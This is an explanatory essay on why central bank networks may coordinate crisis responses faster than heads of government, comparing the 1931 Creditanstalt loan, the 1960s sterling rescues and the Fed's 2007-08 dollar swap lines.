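# Why technocratic networks coordinate faster than heads of government

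## What is claimed, and how speed can be measured

Presidents and prime ministers meet at summits and their foreign ministries exchange notes, while central bankers, bank supervisors, epidemiologists and competition lawyers call the people who do the same job abroad. A technocratic network consists of officials of specialised public bodies in several countries who deal with each other directly, without going through foreign ministries or leaders. The best-known example comes from finance. In October 2008, three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, major central banks cut their interest rates on the same day. Newer networks, such as the government institutes that test advanced AI systems, have done nothing comparable, which raises the question of what central bankers have that others lack.

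The strong form of the claim is that technocratic networks reach joint decisions within days of a shock, while heads of government need weeks or months to respond to something equally urgent. Scholars tend to be more careful. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, calls networks of officials "relatively fast". *Bankers' Trust* (2025), a history of central bank rescues since the 1920s, comes closer to the strong form. It contrasts quick bilateral credits between central banks with loans from the International Monetary Fund and other multilateral deals, which can take too long to negotiate when "days and even hours count".

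People who make this claim usually cite four causes. Central bank governors meet regularly and in private at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, so they already know each other when a crisis begins. They have similar training, a common vocabulary and shared norms about what a central bank should do in a panic. Many are legally independent, with statutory power to take certain decisions without approval from ministers or parliament. They also have standing agreements, signed before the crisis, that they can use without new negotiation. Even if the networks are faster, these causes may not be the reason, since central bank governors may just have easier decisions to make.

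### Central banks, the BIS and the swap line

A central bank issues a country's money, sets the short-term interest rate and lends to commercial banks that run out of cash. Central banks took on their tasks over a long time. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, lists them in rough historical order as managing the government's debt, keeping the exchange rate stable, protecting the financial system and controlling prices. In a crisis the lending matters most. Central bankers still quote the rule of the Victorian banker and writer Walter Bagehot, which is to lend freely, against good collateral, at a penalty rate. Such loans can save a sound bank when all its depositors want their money at once, because the central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs.

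A central bank can create its own currency but not anyone else's. A German or French bank that has borrowed dollars in New York and lent them out for years will need dollars when its lenders stop lending, and the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the euro area, can only offer it euros. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, has the dollars but does not know the bank well enough to want to lend to it. Central banks solve this with a swap line, an agreement in which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency, and the two later reverse the exchange at the same rate.

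Suppose the Fed lends the ECB $10 billion for 28 days, at a time when one euro costs $1.40. On the first day the Fed credits the ECB with $10 billion and the ECB credits the Fed with about €7.14 billion (10 divided by 1.40). On the last day each returns what it received, again at $1.40, whatever the market rate has done in the meantime. The ECB also pays interest. At 3% a year, and with the 360-day year that dollar money markets use, it owes

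$10,000,000,000 × 0.03 × 28/360 ≈ $23.3 million.

The ECB lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area. It chooses the borrowers and the collateral, and it bears the loss if a bank fails to repay. If a bank defaults on $500 million and its collateral sells for only $480 million, the ECB loses $20 million and still owes the Fed the full $10 billion plus interest. The Fed's risk is that the ECB itself does not pay. The Fed would then keep the €7.14 billion, which would bring in only about $9.29 billion if the euro had fallen to $1.30. Few people worry about that risk when the borrower is the ECB, but it matters more with a weaker central bank, so the Fed can refuse a swap line.

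The BIS has no part in such a loan and cannot order anyone to make one. Central banks own the BIS, which was founded in 1930. Its stated purpose, according to its website, is to support central banks' pursuit of monetary and financial stability through international cooperation. It does some banking for central banks and hosts committees, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes rules for commercial banks. It also hosts meetings of the governors, normally every two months, and much of the argument about speed depends on whether those meetings matter.

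### Where the idea comes from

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, argued that parts of governments often deal on their own with parts of other governments, whereas political scientists had long treated each state as a single actor. They called such dealings transgovernmental when cabinets and chief executives neither control nor closely guide them. In their account, these dealings are easier when officials have extensive personal contacts and when departments of the same government have conflicting interests, since an official who is losing an argument at home may find an ally in his counterpart abroad. International organisations help by shaping how officials define an issue and by bringing like-minded agencies together, and people now say something similar about Basel.

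The idea of shared norms owes most to Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of *International Organization*. Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in some field who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply their competence. The shared beliefs about causes look most important for speed, because people who already agree on what produces a bank run can start on a remedy without first debating the cause. Haas, however, was explaining why states coordinate at all. In his account, leaders do not know what their own interests require after a shock, so they turn to experts and sometimes hand the matter over to them.

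Finance fits this theory less neatly than its popularity suggests. Ethan Kapstein studied banking regulators for the special issue, and Haas counted these regulators as one of two groups that only resembled epistemic communities. The other was the economists who prepared the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, whose agreement held only in areas away from political conflict. Haas also accepted that the international distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. *Bankers' Trust* adds evidence against shared beliefs as the main cause. Central bankers in 2008 at first disagreed about what had caused the crisis and how to resolve it, and some of those who received dollars from the Fed had no training as economists.

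Slaughter extended the argument from experts to officials of all kinds. She describes a state that has split into its working parts, with regulators, judges and even legislators each maintaining relations with their foreign counterparts. These contacts build trust and give everyone a reputation to lose. In a talk on the book in April 2004, she recalled a student who had expected to handle diplomatic traffic during a summer at the Canadian embassy but had arranged visits for regulators instead. She used the Basel Committee to explain why such networks can get things done. Its members hold the relevant powers at home, so they can carry out what they have decided, while a treaty needs a separate round of national approval. But she also said that lower-level officials will do nothing important without at least the tolerance of the head of state. If she is right, a network's speed depends partly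 on permission that leaders can withdraw.

Unlike these works, *Bankers' Trust* puts personal friendship at the centre. Its opening story shows why the idea is attractive and why it is hard to prove. In the mid-1920s Benjamin Strong of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Montagu Norman of the Bank of England were arranging credits to stabilise the Belgian franc. Strong then learned that Fernand Hautain, the governor of the Belgian central bank, had not told him that the bank still lacked autonomy from its government. The loan fell through. In October 1926 Louis Franck, whom Norman liked, replaced Hautain, and the same central banks quickly put together a credit. The book reads this as a story about trust, but it is also about legal independence, because what Hautain had not disclosed was his bank's lack of it.

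The book concedes that nobody can predict interpersonal trust in advance or measure it. It relies on archives and twenty-nine interviews, which make it easy to infer trust in hindsight from the rescues that succeeded. Trust also may not be a separate, fifth cause. Karl Otto Pöhl, a former president of the German Bundesbank, thought that close friendships were the real strength of the BIS, so the regular meetings may work mainly by producing those friendships. The effect of trust can be distinguished from that of the meetings when governors change and the meetings go on as before.

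### Why leaders take longer

The other half of the claim concerns heads of government, for whom the standard account is Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Putnam described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one and party figures, legislators, domestic agencies and interest groups at the other, and any of these domestic players may be able to wreck the deal. He called the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap, and nobody can amend it at home without reopening the talks abroad.

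Putnam asked when agreements succeed, not how long they take, but his argument suggests several sources of delay. A leader has to sound out domestic groups before making an offer, and perhaps again after each counter-offer. Foreign partners have to judge whether the leader can deliver, because the legislature may reject a deal the leader made in good faith, which Putnam called involuntary defection. A small win-set (the range of agreements that would be accepted at home) can even be an advantage, since a negotiator who plausibly says "I could never get it accepted at home" may extract better terms. One inference from Putnam's argument is that a leader sometimes gains by appearing stuck. A central banker with statutory power over the decision has much less need to consult domestic groups, and less opportunity to use their opposition as leverage.

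Heads of government are slower partly because they can negotiate larger bargains, tying one issue to another in ways that technical officials cannot. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to extra government spending and tax relief worth 1% of national output, Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth. No energy official could have offered German fiscal policy in exchange for American oil policy. Putnam argues that the package worked because a minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding, and could use the summit to win at home.

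### Four dates

To compare such different events one needs the same few dates for each.

- The trigger is the event that turns a problem into an emergency, such as the failure of a bank or the first report of a new disease. Where a crisis builds up slowly, the choice of this date can decide the result, and any plausible alternative deserves a mention.
- First contact is the first exchange between officials of different countries about a joint response.
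- The joint decision falls on the day when the last body whose approval is necessary gives it. Where the records are private, the public announcement has to stand in for it.
- The effect begins when money reaches borrowers, a rule starts to bind or laboratories can use each other's results.

Response time is the interval from the trigger to the joint decision. The time until the decision takes effect is a separate figure, because the two can differ greatly. After the Bonn summit, Germany and Japan did their part long before the United States did. Carter decided only in April 1979 to free oil prices gradually, and American prices were to reach world levels by October 1981, more than three years after the summit.

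The date of first contact is the hardest to establish. Central bankers prefer to settle such matters secretly by telephone, and governors may agree among themselves before they involve their institutions. Historians often have only memoirs and later interviews to go on.

The dates also help to tell the four causes apart. Regular meetings should shorten the time between the trigger and first contact, and perhaps the talks that follow. Shared norms should shorten the argument over what to do. Legal independence should shorten the time between the officials' own agreement and the joint decision, since fewer people have to approve it. A standing agreement should remove most of the negotiation and make the decision take effect sooner. If a network with a signed agreement still takes months, or one without any agreement acts in a week, the explanation based on standing agreements is weaker.

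### What can spoil the comparison

The most serious objection to the strong claim is that Bonn and a swap line involved different kinds of decision, as well as people of different rank. Both sides of a swap expect the loan to be repaid, so nobody has to say in advance which country's taxpayers will lose. The VoxEU column follows the traditional view among central bankers that they lend to banks that are short of cash, but that the government has to step in when a bank may be insolvent, because somebody must absorb the loss. International cooperation is much harder in that case because it cannot be clear beforehand how the costs will be divided. Disputes over who bears the cost of a joint decision that would benefit everyone are called distributive conflicts, and they fall to leaders more or less by default. A fair test therefore compares networks and leaders on similar decisions, or one network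 across different kinds of decision. For example, central bankers and supervisors can lend to each other within days but have spent years arguing over how much capital banks must hold.

The number of consents a deal needs also affects its speed. If each body whose approval is required has a 90% chance of giving it within a week, independently of the others, a deal that needs two consents has an 81% chance of being complete in a week. With twenty governments the chance falls to 12%, and if each also needs its parliament's approval, it falls to about 1.5%. The leaders would look much slower than central bankers even if each of them acted just as quickly. Real consents are not independent, because governments watch each other, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. A government can rescue its own banks quickly because it needs no foreign approval. The number of consents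 is hard to classify as either a cause or a confounder, because legal independence works by removing consents. Whether central bankers are faster than other officials who need equally few consents remains to be shown.

People also remember and retell the rescues that worked, and scholars have not always corrected for this. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most research after Haas had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. *Bankers' Trust* does better on this point because it includes the failures of the early 1930s and the Fed's refusal of swap lines to India and Iceland during the crisis that began in 2007. A refusal has no response time, so it drops out of any average. If a network answers three appeals for help after 3, 5 and 10 days and never answers two others, the average for the answered appeals is six days, but the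 median over all five is ten. With one more refusal, the median would depend on how long one is prepared to wait.

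## Vienna in 1931 and London in 1964: the Basel meetings fail once and succeed once

### What happens in Basel

Central bank governors have met in Basel since the BIS opened, except during the war years. For decades they met about once a month; they now meet every two months. The Americans had long stayed away when Charles Coombs, who ran the foreign department of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), first attended in 1960. Today the governors of about thirty large economies take part in the main session, the Global Economy Meeting, and others attend as observers. The BIS publishes no minutes of it.

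*Bankers' Trust* counts an informal meeting and the invitation-only governors' dinner, rather than the formal sessions, as the most valuable parts of the weekend. The gatherings had no official form until 1964, when they became the meetings of the governors of the Group of Ten, the rich countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund (IMF) extra money to lend. Governors also distrusted written records. Lord Cromer, who became governor of the Bank of England in 1961, wrote in December of that year that a written record, even one confined to the participants and the management of the BIS, would sooner or later inhibit free discussion. He thought that if central banks had anything really serious to tell each other, the governors should do it directly.

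Such contact might build trust because a governor who hides a problem in March has to face the same colleagues in April. Governors also learn whose figures are reliable, and they can try out ideas without committing their institutions to them. Secrecy is also useful, because a central bank known to be begging for dollars will lose its own dollars faster. But friendship can also make lenders careless. Someone at the BIS remarked in French in the 1960s that in a club of friends one could allow oneself the luxury of certain follies.

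### The Creditanstalt, May and June 1931

The BIS faced its first serious test when it was a year old. On 11 May 1931 the Austrian government announced that the Creditanstalt, by far the country's largest bank, had lost 140 million schillings (about $20 million), and that the state, the Austrian National Bank and the Rothschild family would rescue it. The bank had told ministers three days earlier. The loss had consumed most of its capital, and depositors in Austria and abroad began withdrawing their money. Many of them exchanged their schillings for foreign currency, which the National Bank could supply only from its limited reserves.

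Austria asked for 150 million schillings in foreign currency. The BIS and a group of central banks agreed to lend 100 million (about $14 million), but did not settle the loan until the end of May, nearly three weeks after the announcement. The BIS had little money of its own, so each central bank had to be persuaded to take a share. Austria used up the loan within about a week.

By the middle of June the central banks had a second credit of 100 million schillings ready, on condition that the Austrian government raise a further 150 million for two or three years, so that their own short loans would not become permanent. Only foreign investors could supply money for that long, and Paris was the obvious place to find them. The French government would let the loan go ahead only if Austria gave up the customs union with Germany announced in March. France saw the union as a first step towards a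 political merger, which the peace treaties forbade. The Austrian cabinet refused and fell. On 16 June the Bank of England, under Montagu Norman, lent 150 million schillings (about £4.3 million) on its own, initially for a week. By then the panic had reached Germany, and in September it forced Britain to stop exchanging pounds for gold.

The governors could lend each other foreign currency for a few weeks, and they did. They had no power to open the Paris bond market, to decide whether Austria could form a customs union with Germany, or to settle who would pay for the Creditanstalt's losses, which turned out to be several times the first figure and fell largely on the Austrian state. The first credit took three weeks, even though the central bankers had a simpler question to answer then and a regular meeting at which to discuss it. Accounts of 1931 often give France most of the blame, but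 the French ultimatum cannot explain that delay because it came later, in June.

Personal relations may be part of the explanation. Benjamin Strong, Norman's closest ally in New York, had died in 1928, and Norman had spent the late 1920s quarrelling with Émile Moreau, the governor of the Bank of France. *Bankers' Trust* describes Norman as disliking and distrusting Moreau. Moreau had left by 1931, but the two central banks were still not close. Better friendships probably would not have saved the second credit, because the condition that wrecked it came from French ministers and the Bank of France could not have waived it.

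The Bank of England was still a private company in 1931, and its legal independence let Norman risk its own money without waiting for Paris or for ten other central banks. Norman made the loan as soon as the joint effort failed, but the Bank was acting alone.

### Friends and credit lines, 1961 to 1963

After the Second World War most rich countries fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised foreign central banks gold at $35 an ounce. Britain's rate was $2.80 to the pound. If holders of pounds wanted dollars and nobody else would sell them at about that price, the Bank of England had to sell its own. A run on sterling could therefore exhaust the Bank's reserves before the panic ended.

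Governments controlled this system. Parliament had nationalised the Bank of England in 1946, and most other European central banks also took instructions from finance ministries. *Bankers' Trust* names only two exceptions, the Federal Reserve, which regained its independence in 1951, and the German Bundesbank, which did so in 1957. The Bundesbank's president, Karl Blessing, had watched from Basel as cooperation broke down in the 1930s, and he preferred to deal with other central banks without going through governments.

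The network's first big success came in March 1961. West Germany had just raised the value of the mark, and speculators sold pounds to buy marks and Swiss francs. During that month's Basel weekend Max Iklé of the Swiss National Bank offered Roy Bridge, who managed the Bank of England's currency operations, a three-month credit of $310 million over breakfast. Bridge refused. His governor, Cameron Cobbold, overruled him in effect, and spent the rest of the weekend collecting similar credits from other continental central banks, until the total came to about a billion dollars. The revaluation had fallen in the first days of March, so the response took roughly a week. (The book dates the breakfast to 30 March, but that was a Thursday and does not fit a Basel weekend.)

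These credits became known as the Basel arrangements. Iklé disliked the name because they were a series of bilateral loans between central banks, and the BIS had not created them. An internal Bank of England note described the cooperation as something that "had happened to have started at a B.I.S. Meeting". That may understate the importance of the meeting, which put all the lenders in one town just when Cobbold needed them. The timing was lucky, though. If the mark had been revalued a week after a Basel weekend, Cobbold would have had to wait three weeks for the next meeting or arrange the credits by telephone.

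The loans also depended on the central bankers' willingness to accept some legal doubt, which government lawyers might have needed months to resolve. Iklé asked Maurice Parsons, a director of the Bank of England, for an assurance that the British government would never block the dollars that Switzerland had deposited in London. Parsons answered that he could give no formal assurance, but that he found this inconceivable short of war between the two countries. Iklé accepted his answer. When Iklé and Coombs planned a related operation, Iklé conceded that it probably went beyond Swiss banking law, but said that his board would take the responsibility.

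Coombs turned these improvised loans into standing agreements. In January 1962 he visited Julien-Pierre Koszul of the Bank of France at his Paris apartment, and Koszul proposed a three-month swap of $50 million. Coombs then had to persuade the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides the Fed's operations in financial markets and found the idea "very new and radical". According to a report Coombs later prepared for the New York Fed, the French line started on 1 March 1962 and a $50 million line with the Bank of England on 31 May, followed by lines with the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada and the BIS. Either party to a line could draw on it at short notice.

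The British line had taken much longer to arrange than the French one. Coombs and his continental friends had suggested such a swap in Basel in April 1961, and the Bank of England had turned it down. Bridge wrote to a colleague that he "had not yet come to trust" Coombs, and the deputy governor wondered why anyone paid attention to him. Coombs wanted up to $300 million, but Bridge bargained him down to $50 million. The Bank came round only after private recommendations from Iklé and from Johannes Tüngeler of the Bundesbank, who told Cromer that the Americans always consulted them before acting. In 1963, when the pound was again under pressure, Cromer proposed raising the line tenfold to $500 million, and Coombs gladly agreed.

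This is probably the best evidence in the whole period that personal trust affects speed. British and French officials attended the same meetings and dealt with the same American, but the Bank of England, whose officials distrusted him, took more than a year to reach the kind of agreement that Koszul had reached with him very quickly. Distrust may not have been the only reason. Bridge also had a policy objection, that the swap would artificially inflate Britain's reserves. The bad start did no lasting damage. *Cooperation and the Fed Swap Network* cites an estimate that almost 57% of the $15.3 billion in swap contracts the Fed made between 1962 and 1971 were with the Bank of England.

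The effect of shared views is harder to separate from that of friendship. *Conversations on International Finance* (Coombs, Iklé and colleagues, 1963) records the common opinions of four officials in charge of foreign exchange in New York, Zurich, Rome and Frankfurt, who wrote it after noticing how often they agreed. None of them was from the Bank of England. Either the four worked well together because they thought alike, or they had come to think alike after working together for several years.

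### Sterling, 20 to 25 November 1964

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 and learned that Britain was likely to spend £800 million more abroad that year than it earned. In *The two sterling crises of 1964*, Newton (2007) uses Treasury and Downing Street files to reconstruct what followed. Foreigners held about £4.6 billion in sterling, roughly five times Britain's gold and currency reserves. Before the election, the Bank of England had arranged $1 billion in short-term credits, half from the Fed under the swap line and half from Canada and six continental central banks. The IMF had promised another $1 billion. A first wave of sterling sales passed in October, but a second began in November after a budget that the financial markets disliked.

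Cromer wanted to raise Bank Rate, the Bank of England's interest rate, to make sterling more attractive. On 13 November he asked for an increase from 5% to 6%, and four days later he asked for 7%. Ministers hesitated, and Treasury officials advised them that the domestic economy did not justify an increase. On Friday 20 November Cromer told James Callaghan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, that the credits from Canada and the continent were exhausted and that only $220 million remained of the Fed's $500 million. Wilson and five colleagues met the next day at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and agreed to 7%.

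The Bank announced the new rate on the morning of Monday 23 November. It surprised American traders, and the Fed raised its own lending rate from 3.5% to 4% after the markets closed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Money and Bond Markets In November*. The Fed's chairman, William McChesney Martin, explained the move to reporters at about 4.15 p.m. in Washington (9.15 p.m. in London), according to the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Press conference by Wm. McC. Martin, Jr* (1964).

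On Tuesday the selling resumed. Coombs heard that the Bank of England was losing a million dollars a minute, which would have used up $220 million in less than four hours. At half past five Cromer told Callaghan that the losses came from a basic lack of foreign confidence in the government's policies. At half past ten that night he repeated this to Wilson in Downing Street. Wilson wanted him to organise foreign support, and Cromer replied that foreign lenders might refuse unless Labour cut back its welfare and investment plans. According to the minutes Newton quotes, Wilson then threatened to call an election against the foreign bankers, after which he would be free to do as he liked, "devaluation included". He also mentioned letting the pound float.

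Cromer then telephoned his counterparts in the leading industrial countries and had the money by late afternoon on Wednesday, according to Lobster's *Historical Notes*, a magazine column that is not a strong source. *Devaluation Scare*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 9 December 1964, mentions calls from the Bank of England to other central banks in the middle of the night. Coombs tried his own contacts in Europe and also won the support of the Fed. The two men had many people to reach, as the lenders included Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United States and the BIS.

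The Fed and the American Treasury announced a credit of $3 billion at about 2 p.m. (7 p.m. in London) on Wednesday 25 November. *Bankers' Trust* gives the right hour but the wrong date, the 24th. Callaghan told the House of Commons the next day that the Bank had announced the money the previous evening, that the loans ran for three to six months, and that they carried no conditions beyond one or two minor technical ones (Hansard, 1964). The Bank's review of the quarter called the support "unprecedentedly swift" (Bank of England, 1964).

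The length of the 1964 response depends on which event starts the count. It took about twenty hours from the meeting in Downing Street, two and a half days from the rise in Bank Rate, five days from Cromer's report that the credits were nearly gone, and two weeks from the budget of 11 November. Even two weeks is less than in 1931, when a much smaller loan took almost three weeks.

The date of first contact is less clear. Callaghan reminded the Commons that he had described the Bank as in close touch with other central banks on the Monday, and *Bankers' Trust* describes Cromer talking to his counterparts throughout the crisis. Newton maintains that Cromer avoided asking them for a large loan until Wilson threatened him. Both can be true, because Cromer could have talked to them every day without asking for three billion dollars. If Newton is right, Cromer deliberately kept the network idle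 for several days by holding back the request, in order to force the government to cut spending.

### Testing the causes

Officials had the Basel meetings in both years but standing credit lines only in 1964, and those lines do not fully explain the different outcomes. On 20 November 1964, the unused part of the Fed's line was $220 million, about 7% of what the lenders found five days later. According to the statement of 25 November, the Fed raised its swap line by $250 million to $750 million, and the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances trade, added $250 million. Even if the whole enlarged swap line is counted, it made up only a quarter of the package. The lenders had to agree on most of the rest within a day.

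The earlier agreements probably helped in less direct ways. Seven of the eleven countries (eight counting Canada) had lent to Britain in the credits arranged before the election, so the people on the telephone were enlarging an arrangement they had recently made with the same borrower on the same terms. Britain was also about to repay the earlier loans with an IMF drawing, so the lenders had some reason to expect their money back. The central banks had none of these advantages when Vienna asked for help in 1931, because nobody had arranged a credit through the BIS in such an emergency before.

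Formal independence explains 1964 even less well. The borrower, the Bank of England, belonged to the British state, and in Newton's account its governor acted because the prime minister made the alternative unbearable. Among the lenders, only the Fed and the Bundesbank had much independence. Even the announcements did not clearly separate central banks from governments. Callaghan thanked eleven central banks, while the American statement referred to eleven countries and carried the Treasury's name next to the Fed's. Neither makes clear how much each central bank could pledge without asking its finance minister. The Americans needed a government agency for part of their share, and in 1961 Coombs had needed Treasury permission just to sell marks for future delivery.

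The case that independence matters is stronger for smaller decisions. Cromer waited eight days for permission to change a British interest rate, which a legally independent governor could have changed at once. Yet once he asked for a large loan from eleven foreign countries, he got it in less than a day. The domestic decision took longer because ministers feared that more expensive credit would harm industry and their own voters, whereas the government and the Bank agreed on the foreign loan.

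The lenders also wanted the 1964 rescue to succeed, which may be the most important difference from 1931. If Britain had devalued, speculators would probably have turned on the dollar next, and other governments might have devalued in reply. Newton argues that Wilson's threat made the foreign central bankers choose between their doubts about Labour and their fear of that outcome. They could lend without trusting the British government or liking Cromer. France had political reasons to let the Austrian loan fail in 1931. In 1964 it objected to British policy and American deficits, but it had little to gain from a collapse of the pound, and it joined the credit.

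The two cases therefore do not show which cause mattered most. In 1964 the officials had friendships, recent loans to copy, a shared fear and a borrower who seemed able to repay, while in 1931 they had almost none of these. Regular meetings alone do not seem to be enough, because an institution held them in both years and the officials succeeded only in 1964.

### The friendships weaken, 1965 to 1967

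Support became harder to obtain while Cromer was still governor. In August 1965 he told Martin that things were not encouraging, and the two men, who trusted each other, drew up a plan for a new credit. By telephone and over informal lunches, most of the central bankers seemed to agree. But *Bankers' Trust* describes their meeting in Basel that September as acrimonious. France withdrew, others reduced their shares, and Coombs had to finish the negotiations. The new credit brought money back to London, but it took weeks to arrange, whereas nearly the same people and institutions had needed a day the year before.

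Cromer left in 1966, and his deputy, Leslie O'Brien, succeeded him. This comes close to the earlier test, in which a governor changes and the meetings go on. *Bankers' Trust* treats O'Brien's failure to raise the support that Cromer had raised as evidence for trust. But the lenders' patience had already been running out in 1965, when their friend Cromer was still governor. O'Brien was also asking for help a third or fourth time, for a currency that looked worse each time, which would probably have made lenders more reluctant whoever was asking.

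In the autumn of 1967 O'Brien sought another $3 billion, the same sum as in 1964. The continental central banks would no longer hold sterling even with a guarantee against devaluation, and they told him to borrow from the IMF. Wilson decided on 13 November to devalue. American and British officials kept looking for money over the next four days and seemed close to arranging a short-term credit, with help from Italy and West Germany, when the government gave up. The pound fell 14.3%, from $2.80 to $2.40.

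Critics of the 1964 rescue say that it only postponed devaluation and left Britain deeper in debt. Newton argues that British costs were not badly out of line in 1964 and that the borrowing gave sensible policies time to work, as the trade figures improved over the next two years. He blames the crisis mostly on the large sums that could by then leave London in a few days. On either view, the loan did nothing about the cause, whether that was an exchange rate that was too high or foreign-owned balances that could be withdrawn suddenly.

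The fear that had motivated the lenders in 1964 also proved reasonable. *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* (Coombs, 1968) reported that money poured out of dollars into continental currencies after the devaluation, and that by late December the Fed had itself drawn a record $1.791 billion on the swap lines it had set up partly to help others. The central banks enlarged the network from $5.03 billion to $7.08 billion. By 1971 it had grown to $11.7 billion, with fourteen central banks and the BIS as the Fed's partners. That August, without consulting foreign central banks, President Nixon stopped exchanging their dollars for gold.

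## Dollar lending and a joint rate cut in 2007 and 2008

### Why European banks ran short of dollars

By 2007, the Fed's small standing lines with Canada and Mexico were all that remained of the swap network that Coombs built. Most rich countries either let their currencies float or shared the euro. Allen and Moessner (2010), in *Central bank co-operation and international liquidity in the financial crisis of 2008-9*, recall that central banks with inflation targets seemed to need only information from each other.

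Many European commercial banks had meanwhile created a new need for dollars by lending in dollars or buying American mortgage securities. Some funded these assets by borrowing dollars for short periods from other banks and large investors. Others took deposits at home and exchanged them in the commercial swap market, where a bank sells euros for dollars and agrees to buy the euros back at a fixed price, for example three months later. Both groups had to renew their funding many times before their own borrowers repaid them.

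On 9 August 2007 BNP Paribas, a large French bank, suspended withdrawals from three funds that had invested heavily in American mortgage securities. Nobody could tell which banks had made losses on these securities, so banks hoarded cash, and American banks pulled money out of their affiliates abroad. The usual measure of this strain is the Libor-OIS spread, which is roughly the extra interest that banks demand for lending to each other for three months instead of overnight. On a 90-day loan of $1 billion, a spread of 0.1% adds $250,000 in interest and a spread of 2% adds $5 million. The spread rose sharply that August and passed 2% in late September 2008. By then many banks could not borrow for three months at any price.

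A European bank could still borrow euros from the ECB and use them to buy dollars. It would then have owed euros while holding dollar assets, and would have lost money if the dollar fell, which is why regulators limit such positions. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks held only about $200 billion in dollars and other foreign currencies, and the ECB later borrowed more than $310 billion from the Fed.

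Europe's dollar shortage also mattered to the Fed because it made the US overnight rate hard to keep near its target. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines*, describe how European banks that could not find dollars in their own morning rushed into the American overnight market when it opened. The rate jumped, then dropped in the afternoon after the European banks had closed. They write as insiders, since all three were officials at the Fed or the US Treasury during the crisis, and Sheets had run the Fed's international finance division.

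### Four months to the first swap lines

The governors had discussed a remedy by 18 September 2007, 40 days after the BNP Paribas announcement. *Bankers' Trust* quotes the transcript of that day's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meeting, at which Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, said that he and Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the ECB, had discussed auctioning dollars in America and Europe at the same time, with a swap to supply the ECB's share. They had a similar plan with the Swiss National Bank. The committee did not approve a $20 billion line for the ECB until 6 December, and a $4 billion Swiss line followed within days. The ECB's line came 119 days after the BNP Paribas announcement, much longer than the three weeks the governors had needed for Austria in 1931.

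Writing the contract cannot have caused most of this delay. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Mervyn King, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, arranged a dollar swap with Roger Ferguson of the Fed on 12 and 13 September. The Fed closed its 2001 swap lines after a month, but central bankers had shown that they could set one up in a day or two.

The ECB was part of the reason. According to Sheets and colleagues, it wanted to appear to be helping the Fed with an American problem, and it passed on to the Fed everything it earned from auctioning the dollars. On 6 December Bernanke told his committee that the Fed had believed for some time that a swap would help, and that the ECB had met that day and expressed interest. The committee approved the line that day. Some members had doubts, arguing that foreign central banks held reserves for exactly such occasions, that easy access to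 dollars would make them careless, and that a dramatic announcement might frighten the markets.

The first strain was serious enough to count as the trigger. The ECB lent heavily at once, the Fed made borrowing cheaper within ten days, and by mid-September officials at both were already considering the swap. If the trigger was instead the second rise in the Libor-OIS spread, which began in late November after the spread had fallen somewhat in the autumn, the response took a week or two. That later start is a reasonable reading of what officials felt at the time.

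The Bank of England stayed out until after Lehman failed. King, its governor since 2003, thought that rescuing banks with emergency loans would encourage them to take more risks. He got on well with Bernanke, with whom he had shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, so personal relations did not explain his reluctance. Their colleagues also got on well. Paul Tucker, a Bank of England official who later became a deputy governor, and Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, discussed joint action while walking to a dinner in South Africa, a few weeks before several central banks announced measures together.

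In the autumn of 2007, the governors knew each other, met in Basel, and had legal independence and a recent precedent. But they disagreed about how serious the problem was and whose problem it was. The shared beliefs about causes that Haas describes seem more important here than in 1964, because their absence coincided with the delay.

### Three days after Lehman

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. By then the Fed had raised the limits on its dollar lines to $55 billion for the ECB and $12 billion for the Swiss National Bank. On 18 September it enlarged the programme and added the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. Those of Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden followed on 24 September. Masaaki Shirakawa, the governor of the Bank of Japan, recalled that his bank's line was running within a few days, after an extraordinary meeting in the middle of the night.

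Little formal procedure remained by the next enlargement. According to the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008), the members joined the call at 9 a.m. to consider raising the total from $290 billion to $620 billion, with an announcement due at 10. William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, said that the foreign central banks had decided to ask for more, with some encouragement from the Fed. The Bank of Japan had not yet confirmed. One member asked about the risks to the Fed's own finances, and Bernanke replied that the loans carried no credit risk because the borrowers were central banks. All ten members voted yes. They had already delegated such increases to a small subcommittee, but Bernanke thought this sum too large to approve without the full committee.

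On Saturday 11 October the FOMC completed a written vote that let the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland draw as many dollars as their auctions required. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) record only one new condition, that the New York Fed report back each time one of the four borrowed another $200 billion. The Fed announced the change on 13 and 14 October, four weeks after Lehman Brothers failed.

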